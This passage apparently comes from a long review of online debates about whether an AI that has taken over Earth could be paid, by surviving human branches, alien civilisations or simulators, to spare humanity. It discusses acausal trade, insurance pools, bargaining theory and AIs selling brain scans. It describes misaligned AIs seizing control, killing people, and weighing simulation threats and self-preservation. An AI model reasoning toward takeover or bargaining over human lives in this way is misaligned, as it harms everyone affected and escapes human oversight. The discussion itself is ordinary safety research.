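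Public promises might help an AI estimate how likely humans are to pay. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that civilisations like ours would run the simulations and pay. This evidence could matter most during a takeover, when the AI gives up the most by sparing humans and may still be bad at predicting distant civilisations. The commenter who thought promises mostly unnecessary made an exception for this period, when a well-specified binding commitment might work if people in other branches made it too. A voluntary promise is weaker evidence because it shows what people want while they are afraid, and the AI has to predict what they will want long after they are safe.

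## Rival offers for the same resources

An AI that can predict what humans in surviving branches would offer can also predict offers from other distant parties, including misaligned AIs in other doomed branches, alien civilisations, and anyone who might be simulating the AI. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave these competing offers as one of his main reasons for expecting Matolcsi's scheme to fail.

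The price formula counts only what an AI could make from the Earth by itself. If somebody else makes an offer for the planet, the AI must also consider what it would lose by refusing. Suppose that surviving branches have 10% of the weight, so that nine planets of paperclips make up for one planet spared. If an alien civilisation offers twice as many paperclips for the Earth as the AI could make from it, the humans have to offer more than 18 planets of paperclips.

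But they only have to beat the aliens if the AI can't accept both offers. A paperclipper that owns billions of galaxies can leave the Earth to its humans and sell the aliens a different planet. One commenter, discussing a wider insurance arrangement between civilisations, argued that a profitable trade hardly competes with an AI's other plans, because the AI can use the profit for further trades. The commenter allowed for exceptions, since another deal might require everything the AI owns at that moment, or each trade might make later ones harder to arrange.

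Rival buyers therefore raise the price if they want the Earth itself, or if they want so many planets that the AI runs out. In the second case, they also increase the AI's loss from delay. If an AI could sell every planet it reaches for twice what the planet is worth to it in paperclips, it would lose twice as much from a year's delay, and survivors would have to pay twice as much to compensate it.

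### Two planets of paperclips for one of staples

Soares imagined an AI that wants staples in another doomed branch. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper turns its last planet into staples. He supposed this AI's branch was heavier than the branch of the humans who wanted to save these particular people, so its paperclips would count for more than those humans' paperclips.

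The staple AI may not want to make this offer. Suppose that both AIs have linear values, and that a planet in either branch yields the same amount of either product. Let *a* be the weight of the paperclipper's branch and *b* the weight of the staple AI's branch. The staple AI gives up 2*b* and gains *a*, so it benefits only if its branch has less than half the weight of the paperclipper's. The paperclipper gives up *a* and gains 2*b*, so it benefits only if the staple AI's branch has more than half that weight. The table gives the results, measured in planets in the paperclipper's branch.

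| Weight of the staple AI's branch, relative to the paperclipper's | Staple AI's net gain | Paperclipper's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1 | +1 |
| One half | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Whatever one AI gains, the other loses. Offering three planets or ten instead of two moves the break-even point, but there is still no branch weight at which both AIs gain. For the same reason, a human who values every planet equally can't gain from buying the Earth. So a heavy branch is not enough to make an AI a serious rival.

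Soares may have had a different kind of AI in mind, since he wrote of its "last" two planets. If each additional planet of staples in a branch matters less to an AI, its last two planets may matter little to it, while the first planet of staples in a branch that has none may matter a great deal. It would then be the same kind of buyer as the surviving humans. Matolcsi expected such AIs to be rare, because an AI elsewhere doesn't already have something in our universe that it wants to protect. Even if they are common, they have no particular reason to want the Earth, since the paperclipper could sell them staples made from Mars instead.

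### Buyers with a local advantage

An AI with linear values can also gain from a trade if the other branch is better suited to its purposes. Suppose that the two branches have equal weight and paperclips are equally easy to make in both, but that, for chemical reasons, a planet in the paperclipper's branch yields three times as many staples as one in the staple AI's branch. If the staple AI makes paperclips on two of its planets in exchange for staples on one of the paperclipper's, it gives up two planets' worth of staples and gains three, while the paperclipper gives up one planet's worth of paperclips and gains two. Such an offer could compete with a human one if the Earth were among the suitable planets.

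Matolcsi mentioned another trade between AIs with linear values, in which they make objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. Suppose such an object takes one and a half times as much matter as a plain paperclip or corkscrew. Two AIs in branches of equal weight could each fill their universe with these objects. Each AI would then get two thirds of a universe's worth of what it wants in each branch, or four thirds in total, compared with one universe's worth without the trade.

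He thought this would not affect the deal about the Earth, and arithmetically he is right. The AIs now give up a third more value for every planet they leave to humans. But survivors can also use the combined objects on the planets they give in return, which makes each of those planets worth a third more, so nine planets are still enough if they were enough before.

A commenter on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* described a case in which a local advantage protects the humans. In it, all humans are perfectly coordinated, hold a single AI in a secure box, and can verify its intentions, while alien civilisations are expanding towards the Earth. The AI could refuse the humans' terms and stay in the box, leaving the region undefended, if the aliens rewarded it for doing so.

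The most the aliens can offer is what they would gain from the undefended region. Suppose an AI released now could get 100 units of value from it, while the aliens could get only 80 because they couldn't use it until they arrived. If the humans demand fewer than 20 units, the AI keeps more than 80 by accepting, and the aliens can't match that. In the commenter's picture, humans might get a paradise that expanded at the speed of light until it met the aliens' territory, after which the aliens would gradually take it over. The humans could demand much less if the aliens were close, and they would have no such protection from rival offers once the AI was free.

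Matolcsi conceded that rivals would also compete for AIs that respond to the number of simulations rather than the total payment. One commenter expected rivals to bid up the price of such an AI's resources until no unusual profit was left. Survivors could still trade with whoever ended up owning those resources.

### Whether sellers compete as well

Survivors may also be able to choose which AIs to trade with. If they want to save some doomed Earth and don't mind which, they can trade with the AIs that ask for the least, and an AI that demands far more than it gives up will be passed over. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post suggested that boxed AIs might compete in a similar way, offering larger and larger shares of the universe to a person who could keep creating new AIs. The commenter also raised the familiar objection that superintelligences could all hold out for the same terms.

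Competition between sellers can reduce an AI's profit, but it can't make the AI accept less than it loses in the trade. In the example with nine planets for one, survivors would still have to give nine. Competition disappears when survivors want to save particular people, since each AI is the only seller of the humans in its own branch. Buyers who consider all Earths interchangeable would get the best terms, but they have the least reason to buy, because they could build another Earth in their own branch.

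### Where a benevolent buyer gets the most

In a 2022 post, Soares considers a coalition of friendly aliens across the multiverse who might trade with a paperclipper to spare humanity. He argues that the coalition would spend its resources elsewhere. Because of transaction costs, paperclips take the fewest resources to make in a universe that already contains an active paperclipper. The same reasoning favours worlds with aligned AI as places to secure flourishing civilisations. On this argument, people who want the coalition to do more good in their own world should build an aligned AI there.

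This applies the reasoning behind his remark about Fun to aliens. A buyer that only wants as many good lives as possible can get at least as many by keeping its own planets.

The commenter who discussed the approaching aliens thought that transaction costs were "plausibly quite small". But even removing them would only produce a tie for this coalition. The commenter's other objection matters more, because it concerns how much the two sides can gain. If a typical misaligned AI wants only one tiny molecular shape, then every planet it receives is one that someone else loses. But it might most want a certain shape *not* to exist. Aliens could then give it nearly everything it wanted throughout their territory by avoiding that shape, which might hardly inconvenience them. The commenter doubted that anyone could say with confidence which kind of goal is typical.

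An AI with goals of the second kind would accept much less in exchange for saving humanity. It would also accept less for everything else it owns, so survivors would face more rivals able to make an acceptable offer. The overall effect would probably still favor humans, because an AI with so much to gain could accept many of these offers together.

The same commenter also described a case that supports Soares. Suppose aliens simulate the AI and pay it in paperclips for treating humans well. They could instead use the same resources to build a refuge for humans in their own world. If they can serve human aims at least as easily as they can make paperclips, the refuge does humans more good than the payment. The exception would be aliens who were unusually good at providing what the AI wanted.

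The cheapest-place argument is convincing for a buyer who wants as many flourishing civilisations as possible, wherever they are. But a buyer who wants a particular population not to be killed can't get that from a world with aligned AI, because the people in danger don't live there. Matolcsi is the second kind of buyer, and the argument mainly shows that few distant aliens would be buyers of that kind.

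### Why anyone would pay for humans

Soares asks why distant simulators would offer resources for humans rather than for giant gold obelisks. They could care about many things, and he thinks the little they care about humans would be spread too thinly to win an auction for a star system. They might even reward the AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. He concedes that some friendly aliens might have so much matter, and such steeply diminishing returns, that they would build piles of paperclips to save a few species, but he regards this as relying on charity.

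Matolcsi himself listed a related way the plan could fail. The AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different goals, that a successful humanity no longer stood out. It might then ignore them all or try to please whichever seemed most likely. He thought this unlikely, because few other parties would have as obvious a reason to simulate the Earth just before an AI takeover.

The variety of simulators matters less to a paperclipper that adds up payments. Simulators whose requests don't conflict with sparing humans don't affect its decision. Those who want obelisks or corkscrews and value every planet equally have no profitable offer to make, unless they have a local advantage. Soares expected most of the competing offers to come from sources other than simulators.

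Another commenter worried that some coalition indifferent to humans might have much more weight than the humane one. Pseudosuchians, the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles, were common in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago. Suppose they had a 20% chance of evolving into a civilisation that built an AI aligned with its own values. Perhaps only 5% of the branches since then produced humans, and only 0.01% produced an AI aligned with human values. On these invented figures, the pseudosuchian civilisations would have 2,000 times as much weight as the humane ones. A young AI might decide to find out what the dominant coalition wanted and trade with it instead.

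The commenter acknowledged that an AI built by humans could more easily predict what humans want, since it has humans to study, but this advantage seemed small next to such a large difference in weight. The example also raised the question of whether, if an AI should spare humans to please their more successful relatives, humans should now be kinder to crows, in case a civilisation descended from crows would reward them for it.

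Matolcsi replied that crows are a poor comparison. Some of the people who controlled a successful future would remember fearing that AI would kill their families, and wishing for a scheme that gave it a reason not to. No crow 50 million years ago hoped that its descendants would one day reward primates for treating crows well. This is a good explanation of why anyone would make an offer on behalf of humans in particular. It doesn't remove the problem of the heavier coalition, but that coalition is a rival only if it wants something the AI can't provide while leaving the Earth alone.

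### Models of a compromise among many parties

With enough parties, an AI would have to consider very many separate trades. One commenter suggested that it might instead work out which goal would best satisfy all the others and adopt that. In Oesterheld's similar 2017 proposal, cooperators in a multiverse act on a single weighting of everyone's values.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem in which the parties are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. He shows that the outcome is Pareto optimal only if all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. In a Pareto optimal outcome, no party could do better without another doing worse.

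The weights have to match because parties with different exchange rates between goods waste resources. Suppose one party gives up as much as 3 units of happiness to produce a unit of art, while another gives up no more than 1. The first could produce one unit less of art and gain 3 units of happiness. The second could replace that art at a loss of, say, 1.5 units of happiness. There would then be as much art as before and 1.5 more units of happiness.

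This leaves open what the rate should be. One approach is to normalise the utility functions, for example by scaling each to run from 0 to 1, and then maximise their sum. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise implicitly in this way. One difficulty is that scaling doesn't account for what each party could have had alone, so the sum may be highest when some party does worse than it would have without cooperating.

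He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, where a party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. A party with a good fallback needs a better offer before it gains anything.

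Treutlein also uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. In a dependency equilibrium, each party does as well as it can given what its own choice indicates about the others' choices, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. In an ordinary equilibrium, it would treat their choices as fixed. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium, so parties who can never meet could in principle keep to it. But other outcomes can be dependency equilibria too, so the result doesn't establish that the parties would settle on this one.

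### A bargain between humans and two AIs

The following example applies the Nash solution to a human party with very little weight. Humans control 1% of the branches by weight, paperclippers control 66%, and AIs that want staples control 33%. Each branch has a million planets, and the AIs have linear values. Humans want one planet left to people in every doomed branch, and they would give up at most 1,000 of their own planets to get this. For simplicity, each planet they give up matters equally to them, up to that limit.

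Measured in planets multiplied by branch weight, the two AIs lose 0.66 and 0.33 by sparing their humans, or 0.99 in total. The humans' limit of 1,000 planets is worth 10 in the same units, so an agreement creates a gain of 10 − 0.99, or 9.01. If the three parties can transfer this gain freely among themselves, the Nash solution divides it equally, and each gets about 3.

| Party | Weighted resources | Loses | Receives | Gain |
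|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10,000 | 7.00 | planets worth 10 to them | 3.00 |
| Paperclippers | 660,000 | 0.66 | 3.66 | 3.00 |
| Staple AIs | 330,000 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

Humans in each surviving branch give up about 700 planets, of which 366 go to paperclips and 333 to staples, and keep the other 99.93%. In return, they get one planet out of a million in each doomed branch, which is all they asked for. They give up seven times the minimum of 99 planets because the amount now depends on how much they want the deal as well as on what the AIs lose.

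If surviving branches had 10% of the weight, nine planets would cover the AIs' losses, and the same 1,000 planets would be worth ten times as much to the AIs. If the weight stayed the same but humans had ten times as many planets in each branch, they could offer ten times as many, provided they were willing to give up the same share.

The humans must offer more when the AIs have better fallbacks. Suppose the humans' limit is divided between the two kinds of branch in proportion to weight, so that they would give up to 667 planets to save people from the paperclippers. An alien civilisation then offers the paperclippers a weighted 5 planets for the same Earths. The humans must now offer the paperclippers more than 500 planets, which is within their limit. If the aliens offer a weighted 8, the humans would have to offer more than 800, which exceeds their limit, so they save only the people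 in branches with staple AIs.

The number of parties also affects how much the humans hand over, and nobody knows how many parties there are. If the two kinds of AI bargained as one party, the humans would keep half the gain and hand over only 550 planets. If there were 100 kinds of AI with the same total weight, each counting as a separate party, the humans would hand over about 991. The Earths survive in all these cases, as long as everyone agrees on how many planets the humans hand over.

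### Failing to agree on a price

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on how advanced AIs would deal with each other, distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. In a collective action problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the parties all prefer the same alternative and only need a way to reach it together. In a bargaining problem, there are many efficient outcomes, and the parties prefer different ones. Greater intelligence helps parties reach an outcome they already agree on, but it may not help them agree when they prefer different outcomes.

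In the example above, any trade for between 99 and 1,000 planets would leave everyone better off. If the humans' policy is to give at most 300 and the AIs' policy is to accept no fewer than 800, there is no trade and the people die. Each side has a reason to set its demand without considering the other's, because a side known to give way will get less. The essay argues that being updateless doesn't remove this reason, since two updateless agents that ignore information that would weaken their positions are still playing a game of chicken.

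A common answer is that everyone should demand a fair share and reject unfair offers. This works if nearly all the parties have the same idea of fairness and expect the others to act on it. According to the essay, they probably wouldn't. Two agents might share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence about each other. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents.

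Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. An agent first offers the outcome it considers fair, say 100 each. If the other refuses, it offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, so both get less at each step. The other agent makes a similar series of offers, and they should eventually meet at an outcome that is a little wasteful but better than no deal. Neither agent does better by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

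The essay objects that an agent might refuse to take part. A misaligned AI may be confident that an aligned one will back down. It may also expect that agreeing to the procedure would encourage the aligned AI to ask for more by removing the danger of the worst outcome. The aligned AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose. Parties in different branches would have an even harder time, because they can't exchange offers and each would have to predict the whole series.

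Despite these objections, capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, according to the essay. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more agents accept them. A token trade also has a wide range of terms that both sides would accept, so their demands don't have to match exactly. But the paperclippers in the example gain only 3 planets out of 660,000, so they have no reason to bargain if working out the deal would use more resources than that.

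### Buyers who want something bad done

Some rival buyers might want the humans themselves. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post pointed out that charitable aliens may not be the only ones trying to influence people's bodies and minds, and that others might have a "scary" morality. Soares similarly thought, in the 2024 thread, that friends of humanity would be a small minority of bidders, and that some buyers might want people altered to fit their idea of what creatures should be like.

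Greenblatt considered aliens who would give up a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilisation. They could outbid the humans, but he doubted this would happen. He also noted that people stored as computer files can be copied for free, so one buyer's purchase need not prevent another's. Once people had been saved, running the copies in a reasonable way should take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe.

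Copying makes people easier to rescue but harder to protect, because an AI that has scanned its humans could sell one copy to their friends and another to somebody who wants to hurt them. To prevent the second sale, survivors would have to buy exclusive rights, and the amount they needed to offer would depend on what the worst buyers were offering. Matolcsi's terms partly address this by rewarding an AI for leaving living people free and unharmed and by forbidding torture on the planets it receives, but the AI could still refuse those terms if a cruel buyer offered more.

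Cruelty that nobody particularly wants should be much easier to stop. One commenter imagined an AI that tortures simulated humans for thousands of years to get some piece of information. It could get nearly the same information from simulations without suffering, and survivors could give it a planet for making the change. This would greatly benefit the simulated people at very little loss to the AI. If a buyer wants the suffering for its own sake, survivors have to outbid that buyer. If the buyer is only threatening to cause suffering so that survivors will give it resources to stop, Soares's argument against giving in to threats applies.

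## Joint purchase with alien civilisations

Humans in surviving branches may be too few to rescue the rest, however willing they are to trade. Soares points out that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean expecting 20% of the branches that start from today to survive. The 20% may instead reflect uncertainty about whether a civilisation like ours can solve alignment at all. If it can't, nearly all of those branches fail, and the survivors have almost no weight to trade with.

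Branches that split off earlier should contain more survivors, since different people would have been born in them and some might have handled the problem better. Soares guessed that the split would have to be at least a generation ago. But those survivors have many more doomed populations to think about and less reason to care about this one. The widest group of possible buyers is what Greenblatt calls evolved life, which here means every civilisation, human or alien, that arose by evolution and kept control of its resources.

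### What evolved life could afford

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thought the trade should still require fairly few resources if the share was only a thousandth. He estimated that it would need about a hundred-millionth of expected resources, which is also Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay. Later, arguing with Soares, he assumed that evolved life controls 1% of resources and would spend a millionth of that on saving civilisations from being killed.

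The table runs these shares through the price formula, with each AI giving up a hundred-millionth of its resources.

| Evolved life's share | Fraction it must pay | What an offer of one millionth covers |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 10⁻⁸ | 100 times the AIs' loss |
| 1% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | just over the AIs' loss |
| One thousandth | 10⁻⁵ | a tenth of the AIs' loss |

A civilisation with 15 billion galaxies would give up 150 of them in the first case and 150,000 in the last. The joint purchase is therefore possible in the pessimistic case only if evolved life is ten times as generous as Greenblatt supposed in the middle case.

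Soares was willing to assume that evolved life, most of it not human, gets about 1%. He doubted that it would spend a millionth of its wealth on doomed aliens in general, when it could help populations closer to its own. He also saw no reason in decision theory for it to spend any of that wealth on the "particularly foolish and doomed" ones.

### A pool that members join in ignorance

Greenblatt conceded that the argument for paying is clearest when a civilisation pays to save its own doomed branches, and that he had been applying it too broadly. But he still thought civilisations that didn't yet know their own prospects would have a selfish reason to insure one another.

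He imagined three inhabited planets of equal weight. Each has a 50% chance of losing control to a misaligned AI, independently of the others, and its inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the planets that lose it. A population then dies only if all three planets fail, so its risk falls from one half to one eighth. If only one planet succeeds, it pays the other two AIs a total of about one fifty-millionth of its resources. A planet that would have broken the agreement gets no help when it fails.

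The civilisations needn't exchange messages, as long as each can work out that the others would have agreed. But the winners have to contribute after learning that they never needed the insurance, so they must be updateless.

Soares objected that the more competent members could discover their advantage by thinking a little longer. Likewise, people don't share the risk of cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. The smoker could argue that everyone would have joined the pool before checking their throats, but the others would answer that they don't smoke. They might still help him, but as charity rather than insurance.

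Greenblatt thought the better comparison was with a ten-year-old who hasn't started smoking. He likened the pool to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a being tosses a coin. On tails it asks for a small sum, and on heads it pays a large sum to anyone who would have handed over the small sum on tails. An updateless agent hands over the small sum, and replacing the coin with the 20th digit of pi shouldn't change this, even though the agent could look the digit up. Similarly, planets that could find out by reflection whether their risk was nearly 0 or nearly 100% would all prefer to make the agreement before finding out.

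A civilisation that already thinks itself in danger could still join at a higher premium. If each member contributes in proportion to its own expected claims, one with an 85% risk owes 5.7 times the AI's loss when it survives, and one with a 10% risk owes a ninth of it. The first premium is 51 times the second, but is still only about 6 parts in 100 million of a universe. Soares says that premiums are high because he has much worse odds in mind. He expects the civilisations that want such a deal to bring vastly more doomed branches to the pool than saved ones.

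Soares also compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. To accept it, a competent civilisation has to decide without using the fact that it is competent. He thinks an agent should set a fact aside only if the other party offers more than the fact is worth. That condition may be easy to meet for a late digit of pi, which has no bearing on anything else, but it is much harder to meet for the agent's ability to think well.

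Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist only of civilisations that look about as competent as ours, so nobody would have to fool a superior one. He took Soares to put the risk of takeover at about 85%, which leaves a 15% chance that humanity ends up among the contributors. Another commenter replied that the party to the agreement would be the aligned AI that a successful civilisation builds, and that this AI's reasoning doesn't depend on how competent its makers were. It could consider every physical fact about them and set aside only some logical facts about how hard alignment is. This commenter guessed that if nothing that took fewer resources had saved humanity from a misaligned AI, there was a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade would do so to a substantial extent.

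### When the members fail together

Insurance works because members who escape a loss can cover those who suffer one. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have an independent 85% risk of takeover. About 150 will survive, and each survivor can cover five or six others with about 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ of its resources.

Now suppose that the outcome depends entirely on how hard alignment is, which is the same everywhere. There is a 15% chance that it is easy and all 1,000 survive, and an 85% chance that it is hard and all 1,000 fail. Each member's risk is the same as before, but the pool never rescues anybody, because whenever members need help, none has survived to give it.

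The pool can still work when its members' outcomes are strongly correlated, as long as enough of them succeed even if alignment is hard. If one civilisation in 1,000 does, it can compensate the AIs of the other 999 with a hundred-thousandth of what it owns. If only one in a billion does, it would need ten times what it owns.

Greenblatt expected that they would. Even if alignment turned out to be quite hard, he thought it very unlikely that AI would take over more than 99.9% of civilisations that seem about as competent as ours. He put humanity's risk of takeover at 35% and estimated that about 30% of similar civilisations would survive in the worst tenth of cases, though he hadn't thought about it very carefully.

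Soares considered near-total correlation quite possible. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, dath ilan, a fictional civilisation much better organised than ours, could solve alignment, but Earth is nowhere near solving it. If so, a pool of aliens who look as doomed as humans do is not much better than a pool of all the human branches from the past 12,000 years.

Soares's two complaints about the pool reinforce each other. Greenblatt answered the complaint about premiums by restricting the pool to civilisations of similar competence, but these are the most likely to fail together. Admitting stronger civilisations would reduce this correlation, though they have reason to stay out.

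Members could also deliberately make their failures less alike. The May 2025 post *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*, which links to Matolcsi's, raises the idea of choosing an alignment method at random. Suppose there are two methods, only one works, and it is the same one for every civilisation. Everyone gives the first a 60% chance of working. If all civilisations choose it, there is a 40% chance that they all fail. If each instead uses a quantum device that selects the second method 1% of the time, a civilisation's own chance of success falls only from 60% to 59.8%. But at least 1% of civilisations will succeed whichever method works, and they can rescue the rest with about a millionth of their resources.

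In this example humans wouldn't need the aliens, because the device would give 1% of their own branches, by weight, the right method. Using it requires somebody who can choose for a whole civilisation, which is hard to imagine while rival laboratories are racing each other. It also doesn't help if neither method works, which is closer to the case Soares fears.

### Rescue simulations

Survivors might honour the agreement without trading with any AI. Soares suggested that distant members of the pool could simulate the civilisation that died and let its people live on in the simulation. This would avoid the transaction costs of a trade, and he wasn't sure that working out which civilisation to save is much harder than working out what its AI wanted. Another commenter proposed a similar idea as a simpler version of Matolcsi's scheme. Friendly AIs would simulate many possible worlds, find people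 about to die from any cause, and take them out of the simulation to live in the simulators' world.

Some readers will feel that a scattered copy of themselves in a distant simulation has little to do with them. Soares answers that the misaligned AI may feel the same about distant payments. If it learned that humanity was insured, it might use quantum coin tosses to keep people alive in only a small fraction of branches, so small that surviving there would matter to them as little as the thought of waking up in a simulation after a car crash.

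Competent civilisations would also have other uses for their resources. Soares imagines one that fears a small group of rogues might launch an AI before it is ready. It could study the rogues, work out what their AI would want, and arrange to compensate that AI. He expects many opportunities like this to use up the resources set aside for insurance before any go towards helping humanity.

Whether rescue simulations are a substitute depends on what the members insured. Someone who wants people like those on Earth to keep living somewhere may prefer the simulation. The inhabitants of Greenblatt's three planets want to stay alive where they are, and Matolcsi would give ten planets for living people but only two for copies. A pool that gave such members simulations would not deliver what they joined for.

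### Selling brain scans to aliens

Soares thinks a different transaction is more likely to determine what happens to people. An AI that kills everyone might first record the state of their brains. If it expands through space and meets an alien civilisation, it can sell the recordings. This is ordinary trade, because the two parties can see each other and exchange goods.

It could therefore appeal to an AI that ignores other branches. As *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* explains, an AI that follows causal decision theory might preserve humanity only if it saw a causal link between sparing people and achieving its goals, for instance through peaceful coexistence with other civilisations. A future customer provides such a link. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, so the AI might wait some 50 million years for a customer, even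 if both sides expanded at close to the speed of light. Storing scans for that long should be much easier than looking after a living population.

Soares argued that the scheme in which survivors hide from a nearby AI and observe it is equivalent to the same sale. Suppose the hidden observers give the AI two stars if it has given one to its makers. The AI ends up one star ahead, its makers have one star, and the observers have given up two. If the observers instead don't hide, but buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another, everyone ends up with the same number of stars as in the first case.

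Both arrangements involve the same number of stars, but what happens to the AI's makers may differ. Matolcsi's terms require the AI to leave living people unharmed, whereas an open sale requires it only to preserve something that a buyer will accept. Buyers could insist that the AI keep people alive, but they would then have to compensate it for whatever it lost by doing so during its takeover.

### Contract and whim

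Soares conceded to Matolcsi that the share of aliens acting from contract is "not vanishingly small", but he still expected many buyers to act on a whim.

Soares's evidence was the way humans talk about the reverse case. People say that if they reached the stars, they would buy the victims of other misaligned AIs, give them nice things and teach them the meaning of friendship. They don't usually limit this offer to species that would have done the same for humans. Soares took this as a sign of general goodwill, not of a binding agreement. If humans would act on their values, aliens may act on theirs, and they could want humans for reasons unrelated to human welfare.

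Even well-meaning buyers could get the details of a rescue wrong. Soares worried that aliens might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many humans would not survive. A contract among the members of a pool could limit this risk, since each member would want the others to provide the kind of rescue it wanted for itself. But the members would have to predict what kind of rescue the others wanted, as well as how much they were willing to contribute.

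By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival. If kindness didn't already provide most of what the pool could, he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that the pool would matter on his own view of the risks, and a 20% chance on Soares's.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a broader arrangement in which contract and goodwill are harder to tell apart. The "cosmic host" is whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, such as galactic civilisations or simulators. The host might care about people in regions it can't reach. It could influence those regions by basing its conduct at home on its predictions of what the inhabitants do, provided that they care about what happens in its territory. Its members might also coordinate by modelling one another, which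 could produce norms that cover everyone.

Under such norms, humanity couldn't set its own terms. Bostrom lists several ways of distributing influence, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for civilisations that arose earlier. A doomed civilisation could do well under the first rule but would have almost no say under the second. He argues that people shouldn't insist on whichever rule seems fairest to them. He adds that some prudent reasons for following the norms might disappear once a civilisation knows more about its own situation. Soares raised the same difficulty in the smoker example.

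Bostrom mentions that almost all actual alignment failures, across civilisations, might produce AIs whose goals differ from their makers' in the same direction. Survivors would then have fewer kinds of payment to provide, which would make a pool easier to run. The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* is more cautious, saying that the whole framework depends on assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens, and that these need better grounding.

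### The child and the firefighter

If aliens pay for the rescue, it is unclear in what sense humans have bargained for anything. Matolcsi thought that a human decision to pay after winning is evidence that other powerful civilisations will decide the same way, so "in that sense it's partially 'our' decision doing the work of saving us". Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child's reasoning may slightly resemble the firefighter's, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Another commenter would give the child none, since credit for a decision belongs to whoever makes it.

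Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers as remote as dath ilan. He rejected it for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions should correlate strongly with those of people here. He and Greenblatt argued that such survivors must have more weight than Soares allowed, because otherwise Soares would have little reason to work on AI safety.

Greenblatt estimated this by assuming that Soares is 35 and that the risk of a takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never existed. Whether he was born depended on about one bit of quantum luck, so a little luck 35 years ago can change the outcome in at least a ten-billionth of the branches. That is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵, the weight survivors would have if humanity were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, as Soares had supposed. For branches that split off only ten years ago, about ten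 bits of luck might have spared him an illness and given him one more week of work. If his effect on the risk is spread evenly over a 20-year career, that week would change it by about one in ten trillion.

Greenblatt called the argument messy because it averages over worlds where Soares's work could help and worlds where it couldn't. Soares said he is motivated by the worlds where his choices matter, however many others are beyond saving. He guessed that if Earth is utterly doomed, saving it would now require more than 75 quantum events to go differently. He thought 75 would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, when they could still have changed who was born.

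Even if Greenblatt is right, close relatives of today's humans can't buy much. With a ten-billionth of the weight, they could buy a star for about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of their resources, but compensating an AI for a year's delay would take 100 universes' worth of resources. They would need alien civilisations to contribute, and the aliens' decisions are less closely tied to ours.

How much the child's good intentions matter depends on the rule the rescuers follow. Those intentions would matter a great deal if firefighters rescued only children who would have become firefighters themselves. Greenblatt's pool works this way, because it gives nothing to a planet that would have kept its resources. But aliens who buy humans because they are kind or curious would make the same offer whatever people today resolved to do.

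## Whether a victorious AI would accept, and what people would get

Humans or aliens can help the people in a doomed branch by offering the AI there a trade, but only if the AI acts on an offer it will never see. That depends on how the AI reasons and what its goals are. The table compares four kinds of AI.

| The AI | A promise from another branch | Simulations that reward sparing people |
|---|---|---|
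| Updateless, with linear values | Accepts if the payment, by weight, exceeds its loss | Add nothing beyond the payment |
| Updates on having won, and cares only about its own world | Ignores it | Accepts if it thinks a simulation likely enough |
| Wants only its own survival or reward | Ignores it | May accept on a faint suspicion |
| Dismisses all such reasoning | Ignores it | Ignores them |

The updateless maximiser is the easiest to deal with. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thought that survivors would only need to predict its decision accurately, by any method, and give it more than it loses by sparing humans. They might not have to simulate a mind, which would avoid Matolcsi's moral worries about simulating sentient AIs. But this AI has no goodwill towards humans, so it kills them if the compensation is even slightly too small.

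An AI that updates on its victory could still be in a simulation, because a simulated victory would look the same. Let *d* be the probability it assigns to being in one. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, it should accept if 10*d* exceeds 1 − *d*, which means *d* must be above one eleventh. If surviving branches have 10% of the weight and each runs a single simulation, *d* is 10%, just above that threshold. Once the AI is sure that its world is real, it no longer has a reason to accept, so Matolcsi wants it to rewrite its code before then.

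An AI that wants only to survive needs much less persuading. Matolcsi would offer it a 50% chance of survival for leaving people alone and at most 25% for harming them, so sparing them improves its chances by at least *d*/4. If taking the Earth would make it safer by one part in a billion in the real world, it should spare people when *d* is above about four in a billion. Matolcsi noted that this AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy live forever. He didn't know how to reason about that, but thought it would still spare the Earth because doing so takes so little. Soares thinks a sane AI would treat the lower survival odds as a threat and ignore them. People were still discussing how such AIs would respond to distant rewards in February 2026, when the post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* linked to Matolcsi's.

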